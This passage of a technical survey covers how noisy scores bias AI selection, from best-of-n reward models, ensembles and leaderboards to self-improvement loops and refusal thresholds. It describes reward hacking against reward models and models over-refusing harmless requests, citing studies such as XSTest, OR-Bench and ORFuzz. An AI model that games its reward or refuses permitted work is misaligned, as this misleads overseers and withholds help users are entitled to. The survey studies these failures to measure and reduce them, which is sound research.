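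A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, which could happen because the prompt is easy rather than because the reward model makes heavy-tailed errors. In most of the experiments, κ₀ was the median κ across prompts, so the method treated half of them more cautiously regardless of how reliable the reward model was. According to the paper, the estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 responses and unreliable when the scores form several clusters.

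### Penalizing unusual responses

Reward models often fail on responses unlike their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to detect such responses with a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. This network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual responses. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the response with the highest adjusted reward.

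The researchers trained the second network on responses to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the responses and OASST scored them. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
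| Reward and caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but the reward model added less than a point to the method's accuracy at n = 512. On the other two benchmarks, selection worked better without the reward model. The main benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers, and the results provide little evidence about how caution would work with a strong reward model.

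Predicting the reward model's own features was important. When the second network predicted a random network's output instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Caution cannot correct errors on ordinary-looking responses, and it can reject a response that is unusual because it is exceptionally good. It also uses the kind of linear penalty that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues criticize, although their theorem is about known noise levels and does not directly cover prediction error.

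### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, they may not all overrate the same response. An ensemble can average their scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these rules with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles almost always did better than a single model. When 25% of the preference labels were wrong, true quality still declined at large n with averaging, but not with the other two rules.

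When errors are heavy-tailed, taking the minimum of several models' scores can be safer than averaging them. Under Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³ for large x. The chance that three models with independent errors all overrate a response by more than x falls roughly as 1/x⁹. Averaging the scores leaves the rate at 1/x³, because one huge error is enough to raise the average. However, when the minimum is used, a single model can eliminate a good response by underrating it.

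As with the panels of judges discussed earlier, shared errors limit what all of these rules can do. For J models with equal error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging their scores can never reduce the error variance below half that of a single model. In the example with sixteen responses and equal spreads of quality and noise, selecting with one model yields a response 1.25 better than average. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 1.61, but with ρ = 0.5, five models raise it only to 1.40, and an unlimited number only to 1.44.

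Disagreement between models does not reveal errors they all share. If every model gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. An outside measure of quality can, but noise in that measure also looks like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two independent outside measures, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

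*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles that shared pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. It used both kinds of ensemble, as well as single reward models, to train language models, then scored the results with a larger reward model. Those scores fell most often with single reward models, less often with shared pretraining, and least often with separate pretraining. Separate pretraining takes much more compute, and it did not eliminate reward hacking.

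### Selection inside training trees

Selection can also distort training when a system explores several continuations of the same partial solution. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching for documents. The training system picks branches containing text to which the model assigned low probability, returns to the point before each one, generates new continuations, and compares them with the original branch.

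Early in training, the original branches, which the system had selected, had values 0.076 lower on average than unselected new branches from the same point. Two new branches differed by only 0.001 on average. Selection lowered the average here because the system chose surprising text, which tended to lead to worse answers.

SIPO (Selective-Inference Policy Optimization) estimates a, the change in a branch's value for each standard deviation of surprise, using all the candidates from the previous batch. It then corrects a selected branch's value to

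value − w × a × h,

where w sets the strength of the correction and h is the expected surprise, in standard deviations, of a branch with that rank among that many candidates. For the most surprising of 20 branches, h is about 1.87. If a is −0.05 and w is 1, the correction adds about 0.09. In recorded training data, the model predicted an average gap of −0.105 where the observed gap was −0.078, so it had the direction right but overestimated the size.

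SIPO also standardizes the surprise scores and generates more than one new branch from each selected point. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 51.5% accuracy on questions requiring several searches, compared with 50.2% for AT²PO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. On Qwen2.5-7B, the value correction raised accuracy from 43.0% to 43.4% on its own, and from 44.8% to 46.6% when added to the other two changes. The figures for each method come from the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test questions, so they are themselves selected maxima.

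SIPO applies the same correction to the shared starting point and the selected branch, but the correction is easier to justify for the starting point. A surprising continuation makes the starting point look worse than it is, because the model would rarely continue that way. But if surprising text leads to worse answers, the branch's low value is accurate, and raising it weakens a useful training signal.

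## Choosing models, prompts and training changes by a noisy score

Developers also test several checkpoints, prompts or training changes on a limited set of tasks and keep the one that scores best. Because the scores are noisy, the winner's score is too high on average, as in best-of-n. The error matters more here because developers publish these scores and base release decisions on them.

In a safety test, the same bias makes the winner look safer than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints each fail on 5% of harmful prompts, and a developer tests each on a separate random sample of 200 prompts. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates averages 2.8%. If the developer releases only checkpoints with a measured rate of 3% or less, each has a 12% chance of passing, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the ten passes. When the checkpoints' true failure rates differ, the winner tends to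 be safer than a random choice, but its true failure rate is still, on average, higher than its measured rate.

### Leaderboards

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias on public leaderboards. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can resolve 500 real software issues. A snapshot from February 2026 had 173 entries, each combining a language model with agent software, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. The paper estimates that this score is about 0.9 percentage points too high and corrects it to 78.3%.

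The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An increase that small is weak evidence of progress, though the seven new leaders may still have been better than the old ones. Each previous record was also the highest of many noisy scores, so part of the inflation cancels in the difference between the old and new records.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place model's score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. Among closely matched models, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between models, which reduced the bias in the earlier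 examples, can never increase it.

### How the resampling correction works

The method, called RULER, treats the published leaderboard as if it were the truth and measures how much a smaller test would exaggerate the winner's score. For SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries by their scores on this sample.
2. Take the entry that comes first, and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
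3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a smaller test exaggerates more.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

Each draw of a task includes every entry's result on it, so the samples preserve the tendency of entries to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, but the two leaders tied, so the 0.9 points reported for them is the average of the corrections for first and second place.

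The samples contain fewer than 500 tasks because samples of 500 would underestimate the bias when entries are nearly tied. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one leads by a point through luck. That lead persists on average across the resamples, so the lucky entry scores highest too often and the estimated bias is too small. In a smaller sample, the noise is larger relative to the lead, so each entry scores highest in closer to half of the resamples.

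Xu and colleagues checked the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks before correction and 0.73 points afterward. These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards because each half has fewer tasks.

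The correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks. On one customer-service benchmark with a clear leader, it turned an overstatement of 0.2 points into an understatement of 0.4.

RULER accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. It doesn't account for test problems in the training data, or for developers who submit many variants and publish the best.

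### When candidates share errors

As the first section explained, the bias is smaller when candidates share errors, as they do when they all face the same tasks. If n candidates are equally good and their errors are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the winner's score is too high by

mₙ × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where mₙ is the expected maximum from the first section. For eight candidates with σ = 2 points, that is 2.8 points with independent errors, 2.0 with ρ = 0.5 and 0.9 with ρ = 0.9.

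Viakhirev and colleagues also compared shared and separate test items in 220 cases with the same total number of items. Shared items gave less inflation in every case, typically about a fifth as much.

They also prove upper limits on the bias that hold for any noise distribution. With eight configurations and 64 shared questions, the limit was 14.9 points and the measured inflation was 3.1 points, so the limit held but was too loose to use as a correction.

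A normal approximation can also be far off when scores are close to 100%, because the ceiling limits how much luck can raise a good candidate's score. For three sets of classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight test items each, the approximation predicted an inflation of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual inflation was 2.1 to 2.4. The same problem can arise in safety tests with rare failures, because a measured failure rate cannot fall below zero.

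### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some systems repeat the selection automatically. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies loops in which a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions each round. The loop scores them on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current version. This rule is called greedy acceptance.

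Suppose a change lowers accuracy by e, and the measured gain has normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The loop accepts the change only if the measured gain is positive, so the error must be greater than e. This happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages about 1.53e. When the change is accepted, it therefore appears to improve accuracy by about 0.53e on average, although it actually lowers accuracy by e.

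At a typical level of disagreement between versions, e is about 8 points with 16 test items and 2 points with 256. Harmful rewrites were also common. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task.

When most proposals are harmful, a loop should require more than a positive measured gain. If true effects are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise is independent between candidates, the best rule for a single round accepts measured gains above

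−μ × e²/s².

If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points and s is 4 points, the threshold is 8 points when e is 8, but only half a point when e is 2.

However, the candidates in these loops share much of their error because the loop compares them all with the same current version. Roughly half of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain was common to all candidates in its round. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate ranks first, but it can make every candidate look better than the current version.

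### How accepted errors become locked in

Most loops reuse one selection set in every round, so the luck that helped a version win stays in its score. Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 80% on the selection set. A new version with a true accuracy of 75% will score about 75% if it doesn't share that luck, and the loop will reject it. The inflated score acts as a hidden threshold, which the paper calls lock-in. If the new version is similar enough to share the luck, it may score 85% and win.

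The results fit this explanation. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points expected on fresh items. But the experiment didn't isolate lock-in as the cause or show how many real improvements the hidden threshold blocked. In the one setting tested, with three runs, drawing a new selection set every round did not raise the final gain.

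Reusing a selection set also makes the loop's reported scores unreliable. In a pre-registered study, the final score on a 16-item selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With a 256-item set, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

The problem also occurs in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer that was not built for the study. GEPA started from its own best prompt and used 16 validation items to look for improvements on two classification tasks. It reported gains of 25 points on both, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

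### Stricter acceptance rules

A natural response is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. It uses only items that either the old or the new version answers correctly, but not both. The test starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when the new version is correct, and halves it when the old version is. It accepts the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops.

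In Shawn's main experiment, small Qwen2.5 models solved math problems with a harmful instruction in their prompt. Removing that instruction was the only large improvement available. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on a separate set of problems. PACE removed the instruction and made no other changes. But with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules reached the same accuracy, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE. When Shawn made the available improvement smaller, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

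PACE's guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five on average. The guarantee also assumes a single candidate and fresh items. Choosing the best of several candidates first, or reusing the items over many rounds, breaks those assumptions.

The drawback of this strictness is clearest with small tests. The wealth can reach 20 only if wins exceed losses by at least eight, so on a 16-item test PACE rejects any change with a measured gain below 50 percentage points.

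The pre-registered study found no benefit from stricter acceptance rules over whole runs. On question classification with 16 items, runs using a standard significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points below with the other. Across all settings, choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below greedy acceptance. A rule based on the threshold formula, with μ and s estimated from a pilot run, ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below greedy acceptance.

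Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 test items raised the real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but made no clear difference on grade-school math. These results favor enlarging the selection set before adding a stricter test, although the larger set takes sixteen times as many evaluations.

### Shrinking the gains from deployed prompts

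Over eight cycles, *SAGE* proposed new prompts for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and tested them on real users against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The developers promoted the candidate with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, the share of users who came back the next day.

The measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, the researchers estimated the distribution of true effects from all 19 candidates, including those that lost. The average effect was 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%. They shrank each promoted prompt's gain toward that average, which reduced the total to 13.2%. Simulating the selection and subtracting the expected bias gave 11.1%.

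The least precise results changed most. The first cycle's gain of 5.9% had a standard error of 5.0 points and shrank to 1.6%. The fifth cycle's smaller gain of 5.1% had a standard error of only 2.4 points and shrank to 2.6%.

The corrected total of 13.2% still depends heavily on the estimated average effect of 1.02%. Seven promotions that each gained exactly that much would together produce about 7%, more than half of the total. The reported 95% interval, from 4.4% to 22.7%, is calculated as if this average were known exactly. By a rough calculation, the average has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and including it would widen the interval to about 1% to 27%.

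Retention is also an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot helps people. The developers therefore excluded any candidate that did worse on safety or sycophancy, whatever its retention. In the fourth cycle, they excluded a prompt for shorter replies because it produced sycophantic messages 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt.

### Reporting the result of a prompt search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for benchmark scores after an automated prompt search. Its method, SIREN, fixes the final shortlist of prompts and uses questions that were not used in the search. It splits these questions in half, uses one half to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. It then averages the results over ten random splits. To estimate uncertainty, it randomly reweights the questions, which accounts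 for their effect on both the prompt weights and the scores without rerunning the search.

The experiments used 11 open models and two search methods on mathematics and law questions. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because they use the accuracy of SIREN's own mixture as the reference. The mixture's weights are proportional to e^accuracy, so a prompt with 30% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 20%. The mixture's accuracy is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may exceed it simply because that prompt is better than average.

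A fairer baseline in the paper is the score, on one half of the questions, of the prompt that did best on the other half. The highest score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this baseline in all four combinations of subject and search method. Even this gap may slightly overestimate the bias, since choosing on half of the questions tends to give a slightly worse prompt.

### Comparing the corrections

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score. The table shows the winner's results in percentage points. The last row is a calculation for a model that solves 79% of tasks. The root-mean-square error combines bias and variability.

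| Correction | Extra cost | Remaining bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage toward the average | Computation only | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Resampling as many tasks as in the test | Computation only | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Resampling fewer tasks (RULER) | Computation only | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | Computation only | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Fresh test of the same size | 472 new tasks | 0 | About 1.9 |

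This version of sample splitting estimates the bias from many random halves of the tasks and subtracts it from the full score, so the winner is still chosen using all the tasks. It leaves almost no bias, but its correction varies more between simulated benchmarks than RULER's does, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29.

Shrinkage probably did poorly because the leaderboard includes many weak models. They make the spread in true scores look very large compared with the noise, so shrinkage barely adjusts the top scores, even though the leaders are close together. Shrinkage is better suited to SAGE, where the candidates were similar and the measurements noisy.

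A fresh test removes the bias, but if it is the same size as the old test, its score is about as inaccurate as the uncorrected one because the noise is just as large. The advantage of a fresh test is that it also works after a long search, when the other methods cannot measure how much the search has adapted to the old items.

In the self-improvement loops, shrinking each accepted gain nearly removed the average bias across all runs but left average errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used with 16 selection items. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

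## Refusal thresholds and the direction of their errors

Once a developer has released a model, noisy scores also determine which requests it answers. Some systems use a separate classifier, called a guard model, to score how harmful a request or response looks, and they block anything that scores above a threshold. Others rely on the language model itself, which has learned when to refuse.

A learned refusal also behaves much like a score crossing a threshold. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of seven open models just before they began to respond. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, the classifier scored a prompt the model would refuse higher than one it would answer more than 99% of the time.

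### Why noise usually adds refusals

Suppose each request has a true harm score, and the system adds independent noise e with mean zero and variance σ². It refuses when the sum exceeds a threshold t. Write f for the density of the true scores and F(t) for the share of them below t. For a given e, the refused share is 1 − F(t − e). When e is small, this is approximately

1 − F(t) + f(t) × e − ½ × f′(t) × e².

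The term in e averages zero and e² averages σ², so noise changes the refused share by about

−½ × σ² × f′(t).

Noise moves some requests above the refusal threshold t and others below it. If the density of requests, f, is falling at the threshold (f′(t) < 0), more requests lie just below it than just above it, so more cross upward than downward and refusals increase.

If harmless requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a system with a refusal threshold of 2 refuses 2.3% of them when there is no noise. The slope of the score density at the threshold is −0.108, so noise with σ = 0.5 should add about 1.35 percentage points, for a total of about 3.6%. The exact total for normal noise is 3.7%.

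Noise lowers the refused share, instead of raising it, when the density of scores is increasing at the threshold. For a normal distribution, this happens when the threshold is below the mean, as in Arbuzov's rule. If harmful requests have a mean score of 3 and the same spread as harmless ones, noise lowers their refused share from 84% to 81%. Noise therefore makes the model more likely both to refuse harmless requests and to answer harmful ones. Its effect on total refusals depends on the mix of requests, so it can raise the refusal rate in use while lowering it on a balanced test. Among 10,000 requests of which 1% are harmful, total refusals rise from about 309 to 446. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the refused share falls from 43.2% to 42.6%.

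Astronomers call this effect Eddington bias. Faint sources outnumber bright ones, so random error lifts more faint sources above a detection limit than it pushes bright ones below it. *Deep GMRT 610 MHz Observations of the ELAIS N1 Field* (2019), a catalog of radio sources, corrects its counts for this bias. *Statistics Meet Systematics* (2025) explains that when a density falls exponentially, as e^(−kx), the bias is equivalent to a constant shift in the scores. In that case, noise with standard deviation σ changes the share of requests refused as much as lowering the refusal threshold by kσ²/2 would.

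### Refusals that change by chance

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often refusals change when the prompt stays the same. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A language-model judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

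Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. The average was 24.9%, but it drops to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal. When only the seed changed, labels varied for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had written the same response five times.

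The unstable decisions were concentrated where the rules are ambiguous. On 89% of requests involving copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were this unstable. A threshold model predicts this pattern, because noise changes decisions mainly near the cut-off. However, all the prompts were harmful, so the study could not measure false refusals.

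Even greedy decoding can give different outputs on different runs, because the hardware can add numbers in a different order. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that this changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts, with nearly equal numbers changing to refusal and away from it. Noise could still bias the refusal rate, because two equally noisy runs have the same expected rate, and the changes between them would tend to cancel even if noise had raised both rates. Detecting the bias requires a comparison with less noisy decisions.

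Howard and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison. They tested seven models on three benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and ten times at a temperature of 2.0. Sampling lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, as the derivation predicts. The derivation also predicts that sampling lowers the share of harmless prompts answered in almost every combination, but that share fell in only ten and rose in eleven.

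High temperature therefore does more than add symmetric noise to a harm score. This is probably because refusals begin with a few stock phrases, and a high temperature makes the most likely opening less likely. Some of the changes are small, and the researchers counted incoherent output as neither a refusal nor an answer. Anyone who can retry a request benefits from the errors in their favor, whatever the average direction.

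In models that reason before answering, much of the randomness enters during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored the harmfulness of repeated responses from four models. Holding the reasoning text fixed reduced the standard deviation of these scores by about half in two models, by 38% in a third and by 93% in the fourth.

### Over-refusal and fixed cues

Some harmless requests trigger a refusal every time. XSTest measures such over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, some of which use alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026), a moderation framework, describes the pairs of safe and unsafe prompts as a way to test whether a system distinguishes intent or reacts to keywords.

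*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) suggests that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 seemingly toxic prompts, but some of its labels are wrong. For example, *DDOR* (2026), which generates new over-refusal tests, found that OR-Bench's hard subset includes a question about disguising illicit funds, which a model should refuse to answer.

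*ORFuzz* (2025) searched for harmless prompts that models refuse and collected 1,855 of them. Ten models refused these prompts 63.56% of the time on average. Because the prompts were deliberately selected as hard cases, this rate is weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary requests. If a search keeps prompts after a single refusal, some of those refusals will have happened by chance, and the refusal rate will fall when the prompts are retested.

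There is good evidence that fixed features of a request affect whether models wrongly refuse it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger et al., 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks, often asking them to answer from the viewpoint of a given type of person. The study used greedy decoding, which largely removed sampling noise. The choice of model had the most influence on false refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. The models refused 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Refusal rates by persona ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person.

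Wording can change the size of such an effect without changing its direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when the user claimed to be a lawyer or to work for a supreme court. Paraphrasing the claim changed the number of refusals by only one in 200 requests for Llama, but for another model, Apertus, it raised the number from 34 to 57 with the lawyer claim and from 29 to 55 with the court claim.

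Safety training can create these cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusals that open with a standard statement to models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The standard statements tied refusals more closely to isolated risky words and led to more false refusals. Pairing the statement with a chosen keyword made the model less likely to answer harmless requests containing that word.

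None of these studies separates the over-refusal caused by random error from that caused by fixed cues. Howard and colleagues' XSTest figures give a rough estimate of how much sampling contributes. On average, the seven models failed to answer 9.9% of safe prompts with greedy decoding and 12.1% at a temperature of 2.0. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the most incoherent output, the averages are 10.7% and 11.2%. Most of the over-refusal on this test therefore remains without sampling noise.

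A refusal under greedy decoding could still result from how the request happened to be worded. Separating the causes would require several paraphrases of each harmless request and many sampled responses to each paraphrase. Variation among responses to the same paraphrase would measure sampling noise, and differences in refusal rate between paraphrases of the same request would measure the effect of wording. Any remaining variation would come from the content of the requests.

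### What a moderation score means

A harm score is calibrated if it matches how often requests are actually harmful, so that 80% of requests scored 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for user requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for model responses, from MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which their accuracy did not justify. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3Guard, which was among the most accurate classifiers but often made errors with more than 90% confidence.

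Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a classifier's logits by a constant fitted to labeled data. This makes extreme probabilities more moderate without changing their ranking or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. Contextual calibration corrects a model's general preference for one label, so it can change decisions. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration more useful for requests and temperature scaling more useful for responses.

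Calibration cannot separate inputs that a guard has given the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that returns only a label with one that reasons first. Rescaling the label-only guard's scores with a single temperature reduced its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard placed 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no range for setting a threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content.

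### Moving the threshold or reducing the noise

With calibrated probabilities, a developer can set the threshold by weighing the costs of the two errors. If refusing a harmless request costs a and answering a harmful one costs b, refusing is cheaper when the probability of harm exceeds

a / (a + b).

If answering a harmful request is 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, this probability is 1/23, or 4.3%. In the earlier example with 1% harmful requests, a score of 2 means a 4.3% risk when there is no noise. With σ = 0.5, the same score means a 3.2% risk, so the best threshold rises to 2.125. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 requests, counting each false refusal as one unit of loss.

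| Scores and threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, threshold 2 | 225 | 15.9 | 574 |
| Noise, threshold 2 | 365 | 18.6 | 773 |
| Noise, threshold 2.125 | 284 | 21.7 | 761 |
| Noise, threshold 2.236 | 225 | 24.7 | 769 |
| Average of four noisy scores, threshold 2 | 259 | 16.6 | 624 |

Raising the threshold to 2.236 brings false refusals back to their noise-free level, but lets 50% more harmful requests through. The best threshold removes only 12 of the 199 units of loss that noise adds. Averaging four scores removes about 149, because it reduces both false refusals and missed harmful requests.

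Averaging a guard's scores, like averaging a judge's, reduces only the errors that vary between scores. If the guard always gives the same input the same score, averaging has an effect only across varied inputs, such as paraphrases.

Larsen tested a similar correction for refusals by taking the most common label among several responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The label of a single response matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The most common label among three responses matched it 95.1% of the time, and among ten, 97.8%. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller samples were part of the 20 runs. They also measure only whether the decisions were consistent, not whether they were correct.

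Howard and colleagues' method first checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding, returns that refusal if so, and otherwise samples normally. At a temperature of 2.0, it increased the share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. But it also preserved mistaken refusals, and the share of harmless prompts it answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling. The model can still refuse during normal sampling, so a harmless prompt can be refused at either step. The same problem arises when several checks apply to one conversation.

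### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

Developers often tune a threshold on a small labeled sample to meet a target error rate. Suppose a developer wants to refuse at most 5% of harmless requests and picks the lowest threshold that gives five refusals on 100 harmless examples. With that threshold, the system refuses 5.9% of new harmless requests on average. The true refusal rate is above the target 62% of the time, and it can easily be as low as 2.6% or as high as 10.2%.

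Part of the miss is ordinary sampling error. The upward bias comes from selection, because the developer chose the lowest threshold that still met the target on this sample. In general, if the lowest allowed threshold refuses k of n harmless examples, the true rate exceeds the target α with probability

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k).

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) found the same problem in simulations. Even when cross-validation set the threshold, only about half of the classifiers met the target.

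Finite-sample guarantees build in a safety margin. Conformal risk control, which *CORA* (2026) uses to limit harmful actions by phone-operating agents, adds one hypothetical error to the sample. For false refusals, it requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of false refusals among n harmless examples and α is the target rate. This keeps the average false refusal rate within the target. A stricter approach requires an upper confidence bound on the rate to be no higher than the target. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The table applies these rules to 100 harmless examples and a 5% target.

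| Rule | Examples it may refuse | Average true rate | Chance of exceeding 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the target on the sample | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Upper bound with 90% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

The strict rule lets more harmful requests through. In the running example without noise, the model refuses 91% of harmful requests when the threshold is set to refuse 5% of harmless ones, but only 83% when it is set to refuse 2%. A larger sample allows a smaller margin.

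Very small samples cannot support a strict guarantee. At 90% confidence, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) requires at least 45 relevant examples for a 5% target and 22 for a 10% target, and these minimums suffice only if the sample contains no errors. The same formula gives 230 examples for a 1% target.

Limiting the share of harmful requests among those the system answers requires a further correction. That share can rise or fall from one threshold to the next, and testing many thresholds gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) addresses this by dividing the allowed probability of failure among all the thresholds tested. Tuning for accuracy has a related problem. *FlexGuard* (2026), which scores risk from 0 to 100, can pick the threshold that performs best on a small validation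 set, but that result will tend to overstate the threshold's true accuracy because the selection favors thresholds that did well by luck.

These guarantees all assume that new requests resemble the calibration sample. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned confidence thresholds on development data and applied them to unfamiliar kinds of input. Without calibration training, the guard decided far fewer cases automatically and sent the rest for review. Its accuracy on the cases it decided looked high because those cases were easy.

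### Grading the answer instead of refusing

Near a threshold, a tiny error can turn a full answer into a refusal. In *safe-completions*, a training method from OpenAI, the model can instead give a partial or high-level answer when full detail would be unsafe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for a response as

r = h × s,

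where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can earn a high reward if it explains itself and offers safe alternatives.

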